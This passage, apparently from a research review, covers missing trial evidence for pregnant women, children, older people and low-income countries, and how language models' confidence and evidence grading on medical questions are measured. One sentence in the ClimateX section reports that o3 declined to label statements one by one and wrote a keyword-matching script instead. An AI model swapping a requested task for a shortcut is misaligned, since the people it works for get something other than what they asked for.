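Nearly all drug trials exclude pregnant women. *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions* (Manfrin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers applications that the UK medicines regulator received between February 2019 and October 2023. Pregnant women could take part in 52 of the trials (1.1%) and breastfeeding women in 26 (0.6%). These percentages somewhat exaggerate the neglect, because many of the trials concerned cancers and other diseases that few pregnant women have. But 52 is still only 3.4% of the number of trials open to women who could become pregnant (1,528).

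Moayad and colleagues cite a figure that 348 of 367 industry trials of medicines already on sale excluded pregnant women without giving a reason. Sponsors fear lawsuits if a pregnancy goes wrong, insurance adds to the cost, and pregnant women are a small market. The US regulator doesn't require companies to study them. Some trials that don't test a drug also exclude pregnant women, such as one of a digital health programme for people with diabetes.

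Moayad and colleagues argue that excluding pregnant women from trials only moves the risk into ordinary care. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe abnormalities in about 10,000 babies. A closely monitored trial might have revealed the danger sooner and harmed fewer babies.

Doctors know little about how safe many drugs are during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Fewer than 10% of medicines approved since 1980 have enough information to assess their safety in pregnancy, according to *Post-approval Activities Providing Data on the Safety of Medication Use During Pregnancy and Lactation*, a paper by an industry consortium. *Breastfeeding Interruption and Resumption* reports that LactMed, a US database on medicines and breastfeeding, listed 1,408 medicines in 2018. Of these, 54% had no safety data for breastfeeding and 2% had sound evidence of safety.

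Some questions about pregnancy have good trial evidence. Trials designed specifically for pregnant women have changed the recommended drugs for HIV and lowered the blood pressure at which American obstetricians start treatment. A tester therefore can't assume that evidence is weak just because a question mentions pregnancy.

### Children

In the UK applications that Manfrin and colleagues counted, 14.4% of trials were open to adolescents, 9.5% to children aged 2 to 11 and 1.4% to newborns. Doctors often have to prescribe off-label for children, which means outside the age range, dose or condition that a regulator approved. *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 46% of prescriptions were off-label and 18% were for drugs with no licence. The off-label share ranged from about 10% to 87% between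 studies, so the average is a poor guide to most hospitals.

A drug can be off-label for children and still have good evidence, because its maker may see no profit in applying for a new licence. *Advancing evidence-based treatment of infectious diseases in children with real-world data* cites a study of the Dutch paediatric formulary in which 42% of drug records were off-label, and 14% of those had high-quality evidence. The definitions differ, but that share is no lower than the 10% Howick and colleagues found for interventions in general.

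Evidence grades are a better guide than drug licences to how strong the evidence for a treatment is. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* collected 605 recommendations, 131 of which had a GRADE level for their evidence. The certainty of the evidence was very low for 53.4% of these 131, low for 35.9%, moderate for 9.9% and high for only one recommendation. Studies of adults made up 21% of all the references.

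Small markets and ethical worries discourage trials in children, as they do in pregnancy. But the United States gives companies six extra months of market exclusivity for running paediatric studies that the FDA requests. Moayad and colleagues credit this incentive with a large increase in paediatric drug labelling and suggest that a similar one could work for pregnancy.

### Older people and people with several diseases

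Although 67.7% of the UK applications were for trials open to people aged 65 and over, that figure can hide a lack of evidence for the oldest patients. It would include a trial with an upper age limit of 70, or one that admits 85-year-olds but recruits none. Manfrin and colleagues couldn't count trials in frail or very old people because the regulator's database doesn't record them. As the statin trials showed, evidence from people in their sixties may not apply to people over 75.

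Researchers often exclude people with other diseases from trials because extra illnesses and medicines complicate the results. STAREE, for example, excluded people with diabetes. Wider entry criteria would help only up to a point, because there are too many combinations of diseases to run a trial in each. Ten common chronic diseases make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three. Most advice for people with several diseases will still rely on inference from people with fewer.

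### Ethnic minorities and people in low-income countries

The breakdown by Manfrin and colleagues covers sex, age and pregnancy but not ethnicity. We could not judge the strength of the evidence for an ethnic minority from enrolment figures alone, because the result for a small group is still very imprecise when trials enrol it in proportion to its size. Ethnic categories also vary between countries, which makes results hard to pool.

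Geographical gaps are easier to see. Of the cardiovascular trials that Bley and colleagues examined, 74% came from Europe or North America and four (0.3%) came from sub-Saharan Africa. Those four had 1,151 participants, or 0.06% of all participants. They assigned each trial to a region by its authors' institutions, so Africans who joined a trial led from Europe are counted under Europe. Money is a likely cause, since companies sponsored 85% of the trials in the UK applications and have little to gain from testing a drug where few people can pay for it.

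An overall evidence grade can hide a lack of studies in some populations. In a Cochrane review covering studies up to March 2023, Hodder, O'Brien and colleagues had moderate confidence in the evidence on child-feeding interventions. None of the studies took place in a low-income country, and only one took place in a middle-income country. The effect of these programmes may depend much more on food prices and family routines than a drug's effect does, so "moderate" could be too high a grade for the evidence as it applies to a family in Malawi.

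### Rare diseases

A trial needs about 1,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 15%. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has roughly 700 patients in the United Kingdom, so a trial there would be too small even if all of them volunteered.

In Howick and colleagues' sample, 1 of the 36 interventions from Cochrane's group for cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome. But the group for gynaecological, brain and rare cancers had 5 of 36, slightly above average. Rarity matters less when a treatment works very well. If a drug cut the risk from 50% to 10%, a trial of about 40 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

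### Which gaps could serve as labels in a test?

Testing a model requires labeling each question with the strength of the evidence for a particular patient group, treatment and outcome. A finding that 1.1% of trials admit pregnant women shows a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't measure how strong the evidence is for any one drug in pregnancy.

Evidence labels for testing a model are easiest to find for children and breastfeeding women. Besides the graded off-label recommendations, *Evidence certainty in neonatology* compiles 443 graded outcomes from 49 Cochrane reviews, including 180 outcomes for medications. LactMed could provide evidence labels for individual drugs used during breastfeeding. For pregnancy, a tester could check which drug labels contain human data, though *Maternal and Pediatric Precision in Therapeutic Knowledge Portal (MPRINT-KP)* reports that many contain only stock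 phrases and that about 30% of 220,227 US labels had any data on pregnancy, nursing or children.

| Patient group | Possible source of labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Children | GRADE levels of off-label recommendations; graded newborn outcomes | Off-label set has only one high grade, so it needs matching adult questions |
| Breastfeeding women | LactMed entries | Reference works disagree about the same drug |
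| Pregnant women | Guideline grades; human data in drug labels | A missing label entry may not mean missing research |
| People over 75 | USPSTF "insufficient" statements | Few questions |
| Women | Trials that report results by sex | One grade usually covers both sexes |
| People in low-income countries | Reviews that state where studies took place | The overall grade may ignore the gap |
| Ethnic minorities; people with several diseases or a rare disease | New grading by experts, one question at a time | Slow, and raters will differ |

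Women are the hardest case. The gap in evidence about their care is well documented, but it yields few labels specific to women because raters grade the evidence the same for everyone unless trials show a credible difference between the sexes. Existing model benchmarks don't supply the missing labels. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) contains 96 questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, regardless of how strong the evidence was.

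Every label also needs a date, since a single large trial such as STAREE can make "insufficient" out of date for some outcomes.

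## How is a model's confidence measured, and how accurate is it on medical questions?

To test whether a model's confidence follows the evidence, researchers need a label for the strength of the evidence on a question and a measure of the model's confidence on the same question. The choice of measure can change the result. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was underconfident in one medical study and overconfident in another, probably because the researchers asked for its confidence in different ways.

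### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which works with any chatbot. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options of each exam question. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63%, and it got 74% of the questions right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked for a single percentage instead. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 91%, and it got 78% right. The questions came from different exams, but the similar accuracy suggests that they were about equally hard. The 28-point gap in confidence therefore most likely comes from how the models were asked for it.

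The percentages that models state also fall within a narrow range. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Every model typically rated its confidence between 90 and 100, in multiples of 5. It is unclear what these ratings measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that they reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

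### Reading the token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option letter as its next token. If ℓₖ is the model's raw score for option k, the probability of that option is

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. This takes almost no extra computing, but the company has to release the numbers. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because they couldn't get probabilities for them, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.

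It's also easy to measure confidence from the wrong tokens. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found that Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter. Counting only the Latin letters missed about half of the probability.

Token probabilities work less well for paragraph-length answers, which patients usually want, because equivalent phrases such as "lowers the risk" and "reduces the risk" compete for probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges, and stated percentages. In a smaller check without answer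 options, hedges did better than token probabilities, which then mostly measured how fluent the text was.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Semantic entropy gets around the problem of phrasing. The researcher collects several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers ten times whether a drug prevents strokes in people over 80. Seven answers mean "yes", two mean "no" and one means "nobody knows". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. Ten matching answers would give 0, and an even three-way split would give 1.10. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that estimates p(c) from the token probabilities.

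Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a second model has to decide which of them match. Agreement among the answers also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On poorly studied questions, a model that answers "trials have not settled this" ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero, the same as one that answers "yes" ten times, so the tester has to look at the answer as well as the entropy.

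### Scoring hedges and refusals

Someone has to interpret a hedge before it can be given a number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 phrases conveyed. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. A program then scored new phrases by their similarity to these, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points. Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower scores than speakers of the other languages did.

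Scores like these don't apply to GRADE's wording, because the readers judged how confident the model sounded that its answer was correct, whereas GRADE's "probably reduces" describes the quality of the research. Anyone scoring hedges has to decide which of these to measure.

Abstention is the coarsest measure of confidence, since a model either answers or doesn't, and it can rank models differently from stated confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, removed the correct option from each, and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the new option on 38% of questions and GPT-5 on only 19%. However, GPT-5's average stated confidence was 12 points lower than on the original questions, compared with a drop of 5 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was also safer when measured by confident errors, giving a wrong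 answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies treated abstention and stated confidence as separate issues, and these results are a good reason to measure them together.

I would not read too much into the abstention rates themselves.

The questions still contained all the original facts and were missing only the correct option, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. Picking the closest remaining option is defensible.

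### Three scores from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets four of the 90% answers and two of the 60% answers right.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, with two bins that each hold half the answers, ECE might be 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

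The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The five answers at 90% contribute 4 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.85, and the five at 60% contribute 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40. Dividing the total by ten gives a score of 0.225.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

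The table scores the same ten answers with two other sets of confidence figures.

| Confidence on the two sets of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The model in the bottom row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as with the model that was always "75% sure". AUROC measures this fault, but not the overconfidence of the model in the top row. The Brier score is affected by both faults but doesn't show which one is present. Its scale also varies. Mariya adds up the squared errors over all the options, so those scores run from 0 to 2.

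The most relevant score depends on how the confidence will be used. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that the method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was among the worst calibrated on several models. It recommends a method that separates answers well for deciding when a system should abstain, and a well-calibrated one for confidence figures that clinicians will see. All three scores compare confidence with correctness, and none uses evidence strength.

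### Results on medical exams

In the older models, stated confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Across the 12 models that Omar and colleagues tested, it averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The widest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B. Weaker models also tended to be more confident than stronger ones.

In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave 237 questions from the Chinese nursing exam to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Sider Fusion, a service that switches between models. The models gave 94% to 99% of all their answers a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, including 88% to 94% of their wrong answers. When the researchers replied "Your answer is incorrect, please try again", each model changed about a third of its answers.

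A useful confidence score should differ between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V3 was the only model whose share of high scores did not differ significantly between the two. The paper gets the test backwards by treating DeepSeek as a partial exception for this reason.

Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.87 with token probabilities and about 0.70 with stated confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the figures were 0.71 and 0.51. GPT-4o was right on 98% of answers when its token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% when it was below. Stated confidence separated the answers less well, with 95% right in the higher group and 79% in the lower. The Brier scores barely reflect this difference, at 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated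 confidence.

A model's token probabilities can still be far too high for its accuracy. Mariya tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Jais and Qwen2.5, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions. Qwen2.5 gave its answer a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 across both models and languages.

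Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removed 82% to 93% of that error. It divides every raw score by one number, T, before the scores become probabilities, so the model's choice of answer doesn't change. The best T for Qwen in English was 8.7. If a model gives 99% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly, a T of 8.7 lowers the 99% to 39%. It would lower 99.99% to 52%.

The correction worked partly by making confidence more uniform across questions. On 98% of the Arabic questions, Jais's corrected confidence fell into two narrow bins around 30%, close to the model's overall accuracy, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Qwen's confidence remained more useful. If Qwen had answered only the 20% of English questions on which it most clearly favoured one answer, its error rate would have fallen from 44% to 10%.

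One temperature may not suit every patient group. Qwen needed a temperature of 10.9 on the Arabic questions, though these also covered different subjects. A temperature fitted to a whole exam corrects the model's confidence on average, so it could leave the model overconfident about a group that appears in only a few questions.

### Newer models

GPT-5 was much better calibrated than its predecessors on the Indian exam questions. It got 83% right with an average stated confidence of 81%. Its ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o. Only 3% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was 99% confident on average but was right half the time.

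Some newer models also do well outside medicine. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions about spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words in books and facts that the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is also a recent model.

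One of the unknowable questions was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models generally lowered their confidence to about 25% on questions like this, so they can evidently report low confidence when they lack a fact that somebody else knows. If researchers haven't studied a medical question, nobody knows the answer, and a model would have to recognise that gap in the literature to report low confidence. The gap can be hard to see when many texts repeat the same untested advice.

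A model's confidence can also be well calibrated on average but less reliable on some types of question. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) used semantic entropy to compare types of clinical question. On the harder types, models made more errors and their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If questions with little evidence are among the harder ones, confidence may be least informative on the questions where readers most need it.

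### Does "likely" match a model's internal confidence?

Most people who use a chatbot see only its wording, not a probability. Even when a model states its confidence as a number, that number is a poor guide to its internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with token probabilities on eight multiple-choice tasks. When they averaged each model's results by task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. On individual questions it averaged 0.135, so one measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other.

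This is partly because both measures cluster near the top of the scale in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Studies disagree about how this training affects stated confidence. Zhang's team found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models (ECE 0.29) than in base models (0.19), while Terranova and colleagues found that tuning improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. The prompts may explain the difference, since Zhang's team showed the base models two worked examples of the format.

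A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them in its own way, as long as it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how often its repeated answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

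Within a dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also had similar average confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% of their mean, so "possibly" and "probably" could reflect nearly the same internal confidence. The order of the hedges appeared fairly stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from counting unhedged sentences as a category. Without them, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A tester who compares hedges between patient groups should therefore keep the task and format the same for every group.

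Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, come closest to testing whether a model's wording follows the amount of evidence. They gave simulated predictions about events such as cancer, floods and severe drug reactions to nine models, mostly small but including GPT-5.4. Each prediction had a known probability and a known amount of data behind it, equivalent to 50 to 950 earlier cases. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

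The models were generally consistent when the researchers repeated a question, but they often used a weaker phrase for a higher number. They did substantially worse on certainty than on likelihood, and supplying the probability and sample size directly did not fix the problem. So the models had trouble describing the amount of data even when the prompt stated it, and with a real medical question they would first have to work out how much research exists.

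Readers can also misjudge a model's confidence from its wording. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), "likely" means 80% to chatbots and 65% to people. The study compared how models and people convert such words into percentages, as one of the researchers explains in Fortune (2026). A patient may therefore take a chatbot's "likely" as a weaker claim than the model's own scale implies.

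### Why exam questions cannot settle the matter

Examiners need questions with one agreed best answer, so they mostly avoid topics on which the evidence is weak and experts disagree. Omar and colleagues used questions from licensing exams based on recognised textbooks and guidelines. A question about starting a statin in an 80-year-old with diabetes would be hard to mark unless one option was "the evidence is insufficient". Tahermazandarani and colleagues criticise medical benchmarks for assuming that the correct answer is always among the options. In *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it can be unclear which medical answer is correct when guidelines change or experts differ, and they would have clinicians review such answers.

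*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, but it has the same limit because it counts an answer as correct when it matches a reference option.

Exams include some weakly supported claims because guidelines contain them. An answer key marks these claims correct just as it does claims backed by 20 large trials, so a model that has memorised the guidelines can be well calibrated on these exams even if its confidence doesn't reflect the strength of the evidence.

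A model can also have low confidence on an exam question when the evidence for the answer is strong. For example, it may be unsure which enzyme is missing in a rare inherited disease because few texts mention it, even though the answer is settled. Guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke on weak evidence, and a model trained on those guidelines could be sure about the stockings but unsure about the enzyme. It would then be more confident where the evidence is weaker, and an exam based on the same guidelines would not reveal the problem.

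Even with evidence labels added, an ordinary exam would contain too few questions about weakly supported claims to measure a model's accuracy on them precisely. If such questions made up 5% of a 500-question test, there would be 25. If a model answered 60% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. Dividing the 25 among seven patient groups would leave three or four for each.

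## Can models say how strong the evidence for a claim is?

A tester can avoid the limits of exams by giving a model claims whose evidence has already been graded and asking it to supply the grade. Models appear to do this well when given the research. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 read cancer papers and rated the strength of their evidence much as experts did. But most people who ask a chatbot about a treatment don't paste in the papers, so testing models without the papers is more informative.

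### Stated grades no better than guesses

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models from families such as Qwen and Llama, six had extra medical training, and four were trained to reason step by step. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 medical claims from six public sources. Of these claims, 20,611 had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. He gave each model 3,093 of the graded claims, one at a time, and had it rate the evidence for each with exactly one of the four grades.

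The median model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Accuracy ranged from 12% for Med42-70B to 39% for Meditron-7B, both medical models. The models' grades had almost no rank correlation with the assigned grades (−0.03 without examples, 0.08 with them). The figures without examples exclude six models because they gave nearly every claim the same grade or didn't follow the answer format.

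### A signal in the activations, or in the words?

As a model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the claim's last token and trained a linear classifier to predict the claim's grade from them, using 14,425 other graded claims. The classifier picked the right grade for 47% of the test claims in the median model, about 25 percentage points more than the models' own answers. The paper concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers leave out.

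The paper's own controls weaken this conclusion. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and word fragments in a claim and no language model, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the four grades, compared with 0.72 for the median readout. Combining the two gave a worse result than the words alone, so the activations added nothing to the information in the vocabulary.

The readout also failed on grading systems it hadn't seen in training. Nearly all the graded claims use one of three systems: the USPSTF's letters, the ratings of a sister panel that assesses public health programmes, and an automated score for single trials. After training on two, the readout had an AUROC of 0.52 on the third, which is close to chance. When Tayebi Arasteh held out medical topics instead, the AUROC ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to a perfect 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. High scores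 like this arose where a topic's claims came from a single source, so the readout could score well just by detecting the source.

The readout also worked best in the smallest model. Among the Qwen3 models, AUROC fell from 0.76 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.70 at 14 billion. Larger models generally know more medicine, so a readout of medical knowledge should improve with size. When Tayebi Arasteh pushed the activations of six models in the direction associated with a higher grade, the models' expressed certainty changed no more than after a push in a random direction. All of this is consistent with a readout that picks up vocabulary and house style.

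The paper also claims that models represent evidence strength separately from truth. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh assembled a set of claims with equal numbers of true and false ones at each grade, and found that the readout for grade predicted truth no better than chance. But nearly all the low-grade claims in that set came from one source with one sentence template, and the high-grade claims came from others. The readout could therefore separate the grades almost perfectly (99.9%) by recognising the template. It would then fail to predict truth whether or not the models represent the two separately.

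The 25-point gap between the readout and the stated grades also rests on an uneven comparison. The readout was trained on 14,425 labelled claims, from which it learned how this collection assigns grades. The models had either no examples or eight. The eight were split equally among the grades, which didn't match the test set, where only 77 of the 3,093 claims had a high grade.

Of the test claims, 1,501 (48.5%) had a low grade, so answering "low" every time would have been slightly more accurate than the median readout. A model that did this would have scored higher than every other model in the study, but the rule against repeating one grade would have excluded it from the results.

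### Could any reader have known the grade?

The grades are a bigger problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials, and each of these is the main finding of a single trial. A program estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low.

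One example in the paper, labeled very low, is the claim that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. A reader can't tell from that sentence how well the researchers ran the trial. A specialist might know whether other studies agree with it, but the label doesn't depend on other studies. If a careless trial found that statins lower cholesterol, a well-informed reader would grade the evidence for that claim as high, but its label would be very low.

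Ranking also puts a quarter of the trials in the bottom grade, however good they are. Tayebi Arasteh used ranks because most trials in the database score well on the bias estimate, so a fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them in one grade. A trial graded "very low" may therefore be decent and only slightly worse than one graded "low".

The high grades have a different defect. In the full collection, 395 of the 513 claims graded high are medical reversals from the review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. They are graded high because doctors supposedly had strong evidence for the practice before a trial overturned it, which is doubtful for practices such as compression stockings after a stroke. The text of these claims also describes the trial that overturned the practice. One claim describes how locked boxes for pesticides failed to reduce self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, and ends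 by calling the result a reversal. A model asked to grade the evidence might reasonably answer "high", because a trial in more than 50,000 households found no benefit, or "very low", because the boxes don't seem to work. Only "high" is scored as correct, but that grade refers to the evidence doctors supposedly had before the trial.

The collection misrepresents even the USPSTF's letter grades by converting a C to "low" and both D and I to "very low". The USPSTF gives a C only when it has at least moderate certainty, and a D can rest on excellent trials. Statins for people aged 40 to 75 with risk factors are labeled "low" because they have a C, so a model that knew the trials well would lose a mark on that claim.

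Tayebi Arasteh tested no human raters, so we can't tell what a good score would be. If specialists also scored near 25%, the result would reflect the answer key rather than the models. But some models failed under any key, because they gave nearly the same grade to everything, from syphilis screening in pregnancy to the roughness of polished surfaces.

The most useful claims for comparing patient groups are the 122 from the USPSTF, because topics with different letter grades for different groups became separate claims. Only about 18 of them would have been in the test set. The study also leaves out the commercial models that most people use.

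### Statements graded by the scientists who wrote them

Climate science has a better answer key. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attach a confidence level to many of their statements. The levels run from very low to very high, depending on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. A separate scale covers likelihood, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The confidence and likelihood scales roughly match the indirect and direct uncertainty that van der Bles and colleagues distinguish. Each confidence label applies to one exact sentence, written by people who had reviewed the literature.

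Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (*ClimateX*, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements from the 2021 and 2022 reports, removed the labels, and set 300 statements aside for testing. They told the model that each statement came from the IPCC and asked which confidence level the scientists had given it: low, medium, high or very high. (Statements with very low confidence rarely appear in the final reports.) The same team tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025).

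| Who or what assigned the labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Anyone answering "medium" every time | 33.3% |
| Three volunteers without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| A keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

With 300 statements, the margin of error on each score is nearly 6 points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly higher than it would have by giving the same answer every time, and this answer key contains information that a knowledgeable reader could have.

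Here too, a statement's wording partly reveals the answer. RoBERTa, a small model by current standards with 355 million parameters, did better than every large model that couldn't search. When Lacombe and colleagues gave o3 all 300 statements at once, it declined to label them one by one and eventually wrote a short script that outscored the volunteers by matching keywords. The script answered "high" for "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely".

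Memorization may account for another part. Lacombe and colleagues found that as the true label rose, GPT-3.5's ratings rose more than twice as steeply for the report published before its training data ended as for the two later reports. But the earlier report covers physical science and the later ones cover impacts and policy, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 memorized the labels.

### Overconfident, or squeezed into the middle?

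Nearly all the models rated the statements too high on average. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), the average error in the 2025 results was +0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.44 for Llama 3 70B. Lacombe and colleagues stress that the models were overconfident particularly about statements labelled low or medium.

That pattern needs some care, because a mistake about a statement at the bottom of the scale can only go upwards. The 2023 results show what happens at both ends. GPT-4, with four examples in its prompt, gave these average ratings:

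| IPCC label | Correct rating | GPT-4's average | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 overstated confidence in the weak statements and understated it in the strongest ones. Its ratings rose by about a third of a level for each level of the IPCC's scale, so they followed the strength of the evidence, but over a narrower range. The average error over all 300 statements was close to zero (+0.08) because the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out.

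GPT-4's narrow range of labels matters most to people relying on its answers when a statement deserves low confidence. GPT-4 recognised only 5 of the 50 statements that the IPCC had labelled low confidence. It used that label only about six times in all, and was usually right when it did, but a reader would have had no warning about the other 45 statements.

### What did the search find?

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that poor access to relevant evidence limits models more than poor reasoning does.

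A simpler explanation is that the answers came from search. The IPCC prints the confidence level in brackets at the end of each sentence, and its reports are free online, so a search for a statement may return the original sentence with its label. The paper doesn't mention blocking access to the reports or to the many pages that quote them.

The size of the improvement also suggests copying. Hartling and colleagues found that even experienced reviewers often disagree when they grade the same medical studies, so it would be remarkable if a model reproduced a panel's judgment nine times out of ten just by reading some climate papers. Researchers could test for copying by blocking every page that contains the statement, or by using statements from a report that has not yet come out.

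Looking up a published grade is useful, but most patient groups have no grade of their own. For those groups, the model would have to judge the evidence itself, and this result doesn't test whether it can.

### Cancer hazards

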